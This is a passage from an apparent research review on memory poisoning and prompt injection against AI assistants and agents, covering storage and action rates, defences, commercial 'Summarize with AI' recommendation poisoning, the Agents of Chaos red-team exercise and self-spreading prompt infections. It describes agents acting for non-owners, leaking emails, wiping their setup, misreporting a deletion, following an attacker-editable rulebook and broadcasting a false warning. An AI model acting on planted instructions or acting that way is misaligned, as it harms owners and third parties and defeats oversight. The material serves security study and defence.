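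Claude was the most resistant, and it often told the user what it had found. In the conversation tests, it explicitly refused in 41.9% of the cases where it saved nothing, compared with 4.1% for Gemini. When Claude complied, it usually told the user that it had saved a memory, so an attentive user could notice. The GPT and Kimi models tended neither to warn the user nor to acknowledge saving a memory.

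The manager's model also made a large difference. The researchers replayed 70 conversations from each assistant through five managers. Averaged over the assistants, the storage rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The figures in the table come from Flash-Lite, so a stricter manager would have produced lower rates. The choice of assistant appears to matter more than the choice of manager, although Pulipaka and colleagues concluded the opposite. Averaged over the managers, the storage rate ranged more widely, from about 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant to 57% with DeepSeek.

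### How much depends on the product around the model

A commercial assistant is a model inside a set-up built by its provider, who writes the system prompt, designs the memory tool, and decides how documents and saved memories appear in the context. The researchers tested how much this set-up matters by running three of the models in imitations of each other's products, using 100 of the pairs.

| Model | ChatGPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
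|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5's near-perfect storage rate therefore reflects both the model and its set-up. In the ChatGPT-style set-up, a document appears as plain text with no label, which probably makes it harder for the model to tell where the document ends and the user's message begins. The Claude-style set-up labels documents clearly and warns the model that stored memories may be malicious.

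Some of Claude's resistance seemed to come from the model itself. In the ChatGPT-style set-up, Claude stored 56% of the false memories meant to influence an agent's actions, while GPT-5.5 stored 94% and Gemini stored all of them.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The researchers reconstructed the set-ups partly from leaked system prompts, which may differ from the ones in use. The attack text also used vocabulary from OpenAI's memory tool, so it may have suited the ChatGPT-style set-up best. An attacker who adapted it to another product might get better results there than those in the table.

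A later result supports the view that a model's storage rate does not carry over from one product to another. *ZoneClaw* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an agent modelled on OpenClaw, with four attack scenarios run both at a user's request and on a schedule. In six of the eight combinations, the agent stored the planted content in all 15 trials. The other two rates were 85% and 63%. Fifteen successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 100%. Even the lowest observed rate, 63%, is far above the 6.5% found for the same model in the sleeper study. However, the two studies used different attacks as well as different agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the set-up.

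### From a stored memory to an action

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages by placing 400 false memories among genuine ones and starting new sessions without the original document. For false memories about conversation, a simulated user talked with the assistant for three to six turns. For those about an agent's actions, the model worked on a task in a simulated OpenClaw workspace with its own files. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory.

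In the main retrieval test, a small language model chose which memories to give the assistant. It returned the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests, but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A similarity search that returned the 15 closest entries from a pool of 40 to 60 included the false memory in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations. Limiting the search to five entries reduced this to 3% to 6%.

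That limit made little difference in the agent tasks, where the search returned the false memory at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests. The genuine memories were mostly personal facts, so the false one, a statement about work procedures, was probably among the closest matches to almost any work request.

According to the researchers, ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the context, so no retrieval step can leave out a poisoned one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* compares two open-source agents and reports that poisoned entries affected later sessions more often in Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of each session, than in OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

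When a false memory about an agent's actions was in the context, the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's aim in 60% (Claude) to 89% (Gemini) of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. In conversation, the false memory influenced 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of related exchanges and at most 6% of unrelated ones.

These rates are much higher than in MemoryDojo, where agents acted on 14% to 24% of the untailored instructions they retrieved. They are higher partly because the related tasks were chosen to fit the false memory. In such a task, the agent can follow the memory and still appear to be doing what the user asked, which the researchers consider the main reason the attack works. Invented personal details had a similar effect in conversation, where models often treated a made-up illness or money problem as a firm constraint on their advice.

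Memories meant to make an agent leak data were among the hardest to store, but once they were stored, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44% to 67% of tasks depending on the model. Safety training may make models more likely to reject such a request when it arrives in a document than when it appears in memory as something their user once told them. Agents also followed the false memory more often in server administration tasks (27 of 30) than in social media tasks (5 of 54).

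### The three stages together

The stage rates can be multiplied to estimate how often the whole attack would succeed. For GPT-5.5 in related agent tasks, the calculation is:

0.915 (stored) × 0.96 (retrieved) × 0.79 (acted on) ≈ 0.69

This is only an approximation, because the researchers tested retrieval and use with every false memory, including those a given model had refused to store. In an appendix, they instead followed the same cases through all three stages and counted every failure to store as a failure of the attack. Measured this way, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 65% of cases, close to the product.

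| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Product | Coupled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% | 57% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% | 63% | 66% |

The appendix omits DeepSeek. The largest gap between the product and the coupled rate is for GPT-5.4, and it comes mainly from storage. The coupled calculation puts storage at about 80% for this model. It is unclear why the two calculations differ, since both cover 200 agent pairs. For GPT-5.5 in related conversations, the product is instead too low, at 50% compared with a coupled rate of 58%.

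The rate at which an agent acts on false memories can mislead when quoted alone. Claude acted on 60% of the false memories in its context, but in the coupled test it stored only three of 100, so the attack succeeded three times. For unrelated requests, the coupled rates were at most 5% for agent tasks and 1% for conversations when a model selected the memories. With every memory in the context, they rose to at most 11% and 5%.

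### The check on live products

The researchers also uploaded poisoned documents to the real websites of four assistants, making 25 attempts on each. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times, Kimi 22 times and Gemini 16 times.

All 25 attacks tried on each product had already worked against the same model in the simulation. The check tested whether the simulation resembled the real product, in which case nearly all of them should work again. Claude's 96% is the share of those 25 attacks that worked again, not the share of all false memories it stores. If the simulation is accurate, Claude's rates on the website should be near the 64% and 6.5% measured in the simulation, and the check gives some reason to believe those figures. The check covered only storage, not whether the live products later retrieved the memories or acted on them.

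Gemini was harder to assess because it sometimes replied that it could not form memories even though its memory feature was on, and sometimes reported saving a memory that did not appear in its list.

### Warnings and markers as defences

Pulipaka and colleagues tried four defences in the arrangement where the assistant writes its own memory:

- **Short warning:** a few lines at the end of the system prompt tell the model not to update memory because of something in a document.
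- **Optimised warning:** an automated process rewrites those lines repeatedly, using examples of attacks that got through and of genuine requests that the model wrongly refused.
- **Marked documents:** markers around the document label it as untrusted, and a reminder follows it. The general technique is known as spotlighting.
- **Short warning and marked documents:** the two together.

They tested each defence against the original attack and an adaptive one, which they produced by rerunning the search with defences in place. The table gives storage rates for the false memories about conversation, first for the original attack and then for the adaptive one.

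| Model | No defence | Short warning | Optimised warning | Marked documents | Short warning and marked documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
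| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The short warning alone took Gemini from storing most of the false memories to storing none, but it had little effect on either GPT model. With the optimised warning in place, the adaptive attack raised the storage rate from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi and from 0.4% to 25.2% on DeepSeek, although the paper's main text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2%.

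The agent memories followed much the same pattern, generally at lower rates. With the short warning, the GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek models still had storage rates of 53% to 84% under the original attack. The optimised warning cut the rate to 2.5% or less for all six models, but the adaptive attack raised Kimi's to 37.5%. Marking documents kept GPT-5.5 and Kimi at 2% or less under both attacks, but GPT-5.4 still stored 70% under the original attack and 59.5% under the adaptive one, and DeepSeek stored 40.5% and 22%. Combining the short warning with markers lowered these rates to 15% and 8.5% for GPT-5.4, and to 28% and 14.5% for DeepSeek. Claude and Gemini stored at most 1% with any of the four defences.

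If each provider chose the defence that works best for its own model, the adaptive attack on conversation memories would get planted text stored at most 3% of the time for every model except DeepSeek. That estimate is too optimistic for Kimi, because the main defence tests put the planted text at the end, where Kimi rarely stored it. In a separate test with marked documents, moving the text from the end to a different place raised Kimi's storage rate from 3% to as high as 61%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 4% to 8%.

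The adaptive attack was not especially strong either. It did worse than the original in several cells of the table, and the researchers developed it against a stand-in model, so an attacker targeting a particular product could probably improve on it. On the defence side, they did not test the optimised warning together with marked documents, which would be an obvious combination.

The two warnings did little harm to ordinary use. In 840 tests where a user directly asked the assistant to remember something, it saved a memory in all but one, and the memory matched the request about 95% of the time. None of these tests included a document, so they do not show what happens when a user wants the assistant to remember something from a file.

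### Detecting the planted text

Another option is to check a document before the assistant reads it. The researchers used open models of various sizes to look for planted instructions and identify where they began and ended. With the exact location, the software can cut out the attack and keep the rest of the document.

The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and located the planted text in more than 95% of them. It raised no false alarms. A much smaller model in the same family, Gemma-4-E2B, missed between 14% and 33% of the attacks and located fewer than half.

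The test used 20 fixed styles of attack, many of them conspicuous, and the researchers did not try to evade the scanner. Still, an attacker may find it hard to be subtle. In a comparison of wordings, direct requests to save a fact, which are probably the easiest to spot, succeeded more than 95% of the time with GPT-5.4 and Kimi, while vague hints succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The other detection method uses the activations of the assistant's model, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a document contained an attack. They measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best single-layer probes scored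 between 0.93 and 0.99 across six open models, after training on just 125 documents in clean and poisoned versions.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because nearly all documents are clean. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of clean documents. It would raise more than 500 false alarms for every attack it caught. A provider might accept that if the software only asked the user before saving a memory, but not if it discarded every flagged document.

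Using a probe requires access to a model's activations. The companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have that access, but outside developers who build on those models do not. A probe trained on one open model also failed on another until the researchers aligned the two models' activations, which raised AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence that people try this outside the laboratory involves marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers described company web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

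Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many didn't have to invent the technique, because free tools generate the buttons, which are marketed as a way to get a website into the memory of AI systems.

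Unlike the text in the sleeper study, these prompts arrive as the user's own message rather than in a document, so markers around documents would not affect them. The optimised warning is an instruction to save only what the user asks for directly, and a pre-filled prompt looks like such a request. A better safeguard might be for the assistant to show the user what a link has filled in and ask before saving anything from it.

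Microsoft's report shows that companies tried to plant memories, but not how often they succeeded. The researchers counted distinct prompts but published no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a memory or how many later answers changed. They wrote that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Microsoft's Copilot. The report's examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief signing a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical.

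The sleeper study makes it plausible that some of these attempts worked. Commercial memories were among the easiest to store. Averaged across the six models, memories promoting a product influenced about 41% of later conversations, counting those on unrelated topics. Harm would be hard to see in individual cases, because a person who gets a biased recommendation has no unbiased one to compare it with. Microsoft runs one of the targeted assistants, so it may be better placed than most to find out whether the attempts worked, for example by counting saved memories that match the known prompts.

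### A demonstration on Amazon's platform

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a planted memory could leak private data. Its researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making AI agents, and turned on the memory feature. At the end of each session, a language model summarises the conversation, and the service adds that summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to a year.

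In the demonstration, a user asks the assistant to read a web page that contains hidden text. The text targets the summarising model, so the assistant's answer looks normal to the user, but the summary contains the attacker's instructions. When the user returns days later to book a trip, the assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server.

The summariser was exposed because its input included the page itself. The manager in the sleeper study never saw the document, so it was not exposed directly, but a false fact could still reach it through the assistant's reply.

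Unit 42's researchers played both attacker and victim, ran the test with Amazon's protective filters off, and gave no success rate. Amazon replied that turning on those filters, with their setting for prompt attacks, is an effective defence. Unit 42 agreed that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack and did not call it a flaw in the platform. The test shows what can happen on a real commercial service with minimal protection.

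### Attacks on agents that keep memory in files

Warnings about memory poisoning became more frequent during 2026, but some described a risk rather than an attack. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, written for the security company Forcepoint, explained the danger. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described that work as a threat model. O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) cited the same warning in November.

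Stronger evidence of malicious use comes from agents that store their memory in ordinary text files. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software, and OpenClaw all read such files for information about the user and rules to follow. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) summarises a report by the security company Snyk about a real attack campaign on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. Malicious add-ons altered the agent's memory files so that the attacker's influence would persist. The summary does not cover what happened to the people who installed them.

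They also describe a Cisco demonstration against Claude Code, in which a malicious software package changed the agent's global memory file and a setting that takes effect whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes persisted across projects, sessions and restarts until Anthropic patched that route. In both cases, the attacker's software altered the files, so the attacker didn't need to get a model to save anything to memory.

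It is less clear how easily someone could persuade an assistant to alter its own memory. In an initial exploration, Gadgil and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex rarely overwrote their memory files because of outside content. They then ran their main experiments with malicious text already in the files, and found that it could affect both current and later sessions. They point out that such text could get there without anyone tricking the agent, since many people copy ready-made instruction files from public collections and adopt every rule in them.

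*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports much higher storage rates for an attack designed to make the agent write to its memory, averaging 66.9% on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. The two results are compatible if simple attempts fail and purpose-built ones often succeed. A warning in the prompt greatly reduced storage in these tests, but gave only limited protection once the malicious instructions were in memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) extends the idea beyond memory to workspace files, databases and any other stored data that an agent may read in a later session.

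## Agents of Chaos, two weeks of attacks on live agents

Most of the tests described so far ran a prepared attack against a simulated or purpose-built system. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers instead spent two weeks interacting with six agents that ran around the clock with working email accounts, and tried to make them misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from the exercise and five more that did not go as the attackers had planned. Agents repeatedly acted for people who were not their owners, and in the worst cases this let an outsider rewrite what the agent had stored.

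### Six agents and who could reach them

All six agents used OpenClaw. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a group chat service, owned by Chris Wendler, one of the paper's authors. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used a server owned by a colleague named Andy.

In the paper, an agent's owner is the person who configures it and controls its permissions. Wendler owned Ash and Flux, Andy owned Doug and Mira, and another researcher owned Quinn. Jarvis's owner was a person the researchers invented for a test.

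Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a shell, which is a command line for running programs. At every turn, OpenClaw loads the text files that hold an agent's instructions and personality into the model's context. In private sessions, it also loads the long-term memory file. The agents could edit all these files, so anyone who persuaded an agent to edit one could change how that agent behaved from then on.

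The researchers could reach the agents on Discord or by email, and the organisers encouraged them to look for any way to break the agents. They tried impersonation, emotional pressure, hidden instructions and filling up storage. The *Agents of Chaos* project page (Shapira, 2026) says the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked, and nobody had to approve individual actions. OpenClaw can wake an agent on a schedule, but most of what these agents did began with a message from a person.

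Some of the eleven cases are not attacks. In one, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. In another, Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics kept breaking off with an unexplained error, which the researchers blame on Kimi's provider. The cases below bear most directly on memory, authority and influence between agents.

### Confirmation from the wrong person

Natalie Shapira, who did not own Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. Shapira asked Ash to delete the email. Its email program had no command for deleting a single message, so Ash offered alternatives, including resetting the whole account. Shapira chose the reset and confirmed it when Ash asked, and Ash wiped its email set-up. Ash's owner, Wendler, had not agreed to any of this and had to reinstall the software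 by hand.

Ash stopped and asked before doing something drastic, which is the purpose of a human approval step. But it asked the person who wanted the reset instead of the person it would harm. Anyone reading the record later would find a request, a warning and a confirmation, and might think all was in order unless they checked who had confirmed.

Ash's account of the result was also wrong. Ash said the secret was gone, but Wendler could still see the email on the provider's website because the reset had removed only the software on Ash's machine.

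In a later case, someone other than the owner led Ash to delete parts of its memory. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed the researchers' names and details from its memory files and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete its main memory file entirely. Wendler ended the episode with a single message telling Ash it could stay. He could have overruled the complaint at any point, but Ash had been promising to leave for over an hour before he did.

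### A mailbox opened to a stranger

Another researcher obtained much of Ash's mailbox by asking for a little more each time. Ash had wrongly blamed him for some missing emails and apologised. The next morning, in a private channel, he asked for the subject lines of his emails, and Ash listed only the four he had sent. He then said that his colleagues' emails mattered too and that he was running out of time. Within minutes Ash sent him a file listing the sender and subject of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

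The first reply shows that Ash could limit its answer to what concerned the person asking. It dropped that limit when it heard a plausible reason. Nothing outside the model enforced the limit, because the email tool gave Ash the whole mailbox regardless of who was asking. This is a clear case of the confused deputy problem. Wendler could have noticed only by reading a private conversation or the agent's logs.

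Jarvis failed in a similar way. The researchers had put a fictional bank account number and US Social Security number in its mailbox. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a researcher asked for the text of the emails, it returned everything, including that number. A filter on outgoing text might have caught the number, but one that checked only requests would probably have allowed this one.

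Doug and Mira also listed, created and moved files for people who were not their owners. These are weaker examples, because the agents had a mandate to help researchers, and listing a directory for one isn't obviously wrong. That mandate is very unlikely to have covered giving away other people's emails.

### An impostor in a new channel

The most complete takeover began with a failed impersonation. After Ash refused some suspicious requests, the researcher who sent them changed their Discord display name to match Wendler's first name and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which is permanent on Discord, was not Wendler's and refused again.

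The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the name as proof of ownership. It complied with a request to shut down, overwrote the files that held its memory, instructions and personality, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

The model accepted a false display name and gave the attacker the owner's authority. The attacker's changes also reached the files that OpenClaw loads in later conversations, so one private chat could affect all of them. This amounts to memory poisoning with no hidden text, since the attacker simply asked for the changes. Although Ash's memory files could preserve an impostor's instructions, they had not carried a warning about the impostor into the new channel. Wendler might have noticed that his agent had a new name, but the attack also overwrote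 files that recorded the agent's past interactions.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to compare it with the sender's ID. Ordinary software could do this check before a message reached the model, and a persuasive message would not affect the result.

On 19 February, after the two weeks ended, Shapira used the same kind of impersonation to test whether a false claim would spread. Posing as Wendler, she told Ash that a certain man was trying to harm Wendler and asked it to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its contacts. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

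Several recipients wrote to Shapira about the message within minutes, so people were able to question it, but only after it was sent. The paper does not describe any other agent believing the warning or passing it on, so the case shows one compromised agent broadcasting a falsehood, not a cascade.

### A rulebook the attacker could edit

In the case closest to the memory attacks in earlier sections, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for running the Discord server. The researcher could edit the document online at any time, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file.

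The researcher later added "holidays", days on which agents had to behave in a particular way. On one, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another, it could send professional emails on request without permission.

Ash's memory contained only a link to the instructions. A scanner that checked the document when Ash saved the link would have found nothing malicious, because the researcher added the harmful parts later. The researcher could also change the attack without touching Ash's memory again. If Wendler had read the memory file, he would have seen an innocent-looking link. He would have had to open the document and keep checking it to find the problem.

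The write stage therefore succeeded through ordinary conversation. Retrieval is harder to judge because the researcher reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it. Unlike MemoryDojo, this case did not test whether a planted instruction would resurface during unrelated work.

At the last stage, when Ash had to use what it had retrieved, it resisted more than the original paper suggests. The paper says Ash "readily complied" with the holidays, but in the online version, Shapira and colleagues report that it refused roughly half the time. In what amounted to a small adaptive attack, the researcher reworded the document after a refusal, sometimes drawing on the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

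Ash had administrative rights on the Discord server, and the researcher could use them through the constitution. The researcher added a table of banned members to it and asked Ash to enforce the bans. Ash removed several people, including Shapira, and those removed could at least see that something had happened.

Ash also emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash sent Jarvis the link to the constitution too, though neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. This gave the researcher a possible way to reach a second agent, because Jarvis's link would show any later edits. But the paper does not report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis followed the rules. Exposure to hostile instructions is only the first step in a cascade, and the later steps need to be measured separately.

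### What the agents resisted

Ash, which figures in most of these failures, also resisted some fairly elaborate attacks. One researcher tried to get it to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions. Any agent that followed them would have sent its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning. Ash decoded the text and refused to post it. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands.

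This and the constitution case suggest that Ash was better at recognising things that looked like attacks than at questioning a friendly collaboration. Similarly, according to Shapira's project page, agents can hold their ground when a threat is "sufficiently legible". A test using only obvious attacks would have made Ash look more secure than it was.

Ash also refused to forge the sender of an email, even when Shapira presented the forgery as a harmless technical challenge. Jarvis, which had leaked the contents of its mailbox, refused to alter the stored emails. The researcher pointed out that Jarvis could technically reach the files, but Jarvis would use only the approved email interface.

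In a more complicated impersonation, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be Andy and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but their check was flawed. They messaged Andy's Discord account to ask if it was still him, and treated the reply that it was as proof. An impostor using the account would have given the same answer. The agents also took each other's agreement as extra confirmation, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

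In another case, influence between agents helped. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Mira did it, but Doug refused. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with them. According to the online version, the researchers could not find this policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

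The paper introduces these five cases as failed attempts because the attacks did not unfold as the researchers expected. According to the project page, that is a poor way to describe them, since the agents mostly did the right thing.

### Case studies from a live system as evidence

The exercise was strong because it tested the parts together. Ash's identity check worked in one channel, so Ash would have passed a test confined to that channel. The takeover needed a second channel without the earlier history, and instruction files that the agent could overwrite. In the constitution case, the damage depended on a memory file, an editable web page and administrative rights on a chat server. A benchmark could test these combinations, but only if its designer had thought of them.

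The exercise provides very little evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to show that vulnerabilities exist and did not try to estimate failure rates. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The project page lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour, but those numbers depend on what the researchers tried and chose to write up, so they should not be read as a failure rate of ten in sixteen.

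The cases also cannot separate the possible causes, whereas MemoryDojo could because it changed only the memory system. Ash appears in eight of the sixteen cases. All the Kimi agents were on Wendler's server and both Claude agents, Doug and Mira, were on Andy's, so the model varied along with the owner and the surrounding conversations. The paper does not report anyone trying the constitution or the false display name on Doug or Mira. The worst takeovers involved Kimi, but this is therefore weak evidence that Claude would have resisted them.

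The most serious objection is to the set-up itself. According to the online version, the researchers loosened OpenClaw's defaults by giving the agents unrestricted shell access and no limits on tools. They also departed from OpenClaw's security advice that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers accept that their system was "homebrewed".

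An owner who followed that advice would probably have been safe from the display-name impostor and from the researcher who asked for the emails. The constitution attack would be harder to rule out. It began with a conversation on Discord, but an owner might reasonably tell an agent to follow a shared document that other people can edit. A private assistant would also still receive email from outsiders.

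Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those that are fundamental to current agents. They put the impersonation and the constitution attack partly in the second group, because a model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. This seems too pessimistic for the impersonation, since Discord already supplied a reliable ID and Ash had used it correctly once. The argument is stronger for the constitution attack, but the project page still overstates it in claiming that no improvement in a model's abilities would stop an agent from trusting a document at an address someone else controls. Ash refused about half of the requests to follow such a document.

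Some of the damage also turned out to be smaller than first reported. To build the online version, Wendler used Claude Code to compare the paper with the chat logs and session transcripts, which the site links to for readers to check. The original paper reports that Ash and Flux exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher told each to answer the other. According to the online version, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents stopped it themselves. The original also says the email reset deleted an entire mail server, which the online version corrects to a local email program. The site is therefore the better source on both points, although its summary page still repeats the claim about the mail server.

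OpenClaw also changed during the exercise. An upgrade, which the paper dates to 10 February, fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to run. According to the published logs, the constitution attack took place on 11 February and the false warning went out on 19 February, so the upgrade did not prevent either. The results describe Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and a loosely configured OpenClaw as they were in February 2026. Newer versions of both models have since come out, and the study did not test them.

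## Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent

In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash sent Jarvis the link to the attacker's rulebook, but the paper reports no further spread. Since 2024, researchers have built attacks designed to spread from agent to agent, using text or images that carry a harmful instruction and make each agent that receives them pass them on.

### Copying through text and images

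In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a chain of agents. The first read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others, such as a summariser and an editor, refined its output in turn. Text hidden in the document made the first agent drop its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the hidden text in its output. The software passed that output to the second agent as usual, and the second agent did the same.

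The attacker needs no access to the channel between the agents, because the compromised agent passes on the malicious instructions in its normal output. Encrypting or signing the messages would not help, since each one does come from the agent listed as its sender. In the data-theft version, the first agent read the document and was the only one to read anything from outside the system. The second looked up private records and added them to the text being passed along, and the third wrote code to send the records out.

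Lee and Tiwari compared this attack with one that did not copy itself. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the non-copying attack rarely got past the second agent. When all agents shared the full message history, copying made less difference. With GPT-4o, copying raised the success rate by about 14% for most goals. For data theft in longer chains it lowered the rate, probably because it gave every agent an extra task that could go wrong.

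Overall, the attack worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5. When it failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the malicious instructions, while GPT-3.5 more often garbled them or did nothing useful. Accurate copying helps the attacker, so using a more capable model does not necessarily make a group of agents safer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at recognising such instructions as well as at repeating them.

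Lee and Tiwari also built towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They took over one agent directly and let the malicious text spread through conversation. It reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns and all fifty in the largest after about 10.7. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so the fastest possible spread would take four turns for ten agents and six for fifty.

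Whether the text spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from a language model. A plain version of the text scored 1.94 out of 10 and died out after three turns. The version that took over the towns also manipulated the scoring model into giving it a 10.

Eight months earlier, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had shown a similar spread with an image. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents picked an image from their albums and asked a partner about it, and the partner saved a copy. The researchers altered one image slightly so that agents would pick it whatever they planned to discuss, and would then produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. When the researchers planted the image in one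 agent's album, nearly all 256 agents were producing that sentence by the 24th round.

The paper is best known for its simulation of a million agents, almost all of which were infected before round 32. The abstract describes infection from a single agent, but the researchers planted the image in 1,024 albums to save on computing. By their formula, starting from one album would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions, so the simulation makes the spread look faster than it would be from a single agent, but the basic result doesn't change.

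In some runs with smaller alterations, the image kept spreading but agents stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, so counting the agents that carry the image may overstate the harm.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that a carrier passes it on when it questions an agent that lacks it. The recovery rate, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, here because newer images push it out of the album. The share in the next round is then:

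next c = (1 − γ) × c + ½ × β × c × (1 − c)

The first term counts the carriers that remain and the second counts the new ones. The factor of one half is there because only the agent asking the question can infect its partner.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents carry the image, with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1. The agents form 500 pairs. The questioner is a carrier in 10% of the pairs, and the partner is not a carrier in 90% of those, leaving 45 pairs in which the image can spread. Transmission succeeds in 80% of these, so 36 more agents become carriers. Ten of the original carriers lose the image, so the new total is 90 + 36 = 126 carriers. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with a recovery rate (γ) of 0.5.

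| Round | Carriers, 10% recover each round | Carriers, 50% recover each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 126 | 86 |
| 2 | 157 | 74 |
| 3 | 195 | 65 |
| Long run | 750 | 0 |

While carriers are rare, each one infects about β/2 others per round and has a chance γ of recovering. The outbreak grows if β/2 is greater than γ and dies out otherwise. With β at 0.8, it dies out if each carrier has at least a 40% chance of recovering per round.

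Epidemiologists express the same threshold as R₀ = 1, where R₀ is the average number of new cases that one early case causes before it recovers. Here R₀ is β/2γ, which is 4 in the first column and 0.8 in the second. An outbreak with R₀ below 1 can still do damage, because one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R₀) cases, including the first, or five when R₀ is 0.8. When R₀ is above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first carrier may recover before it infects anyone.

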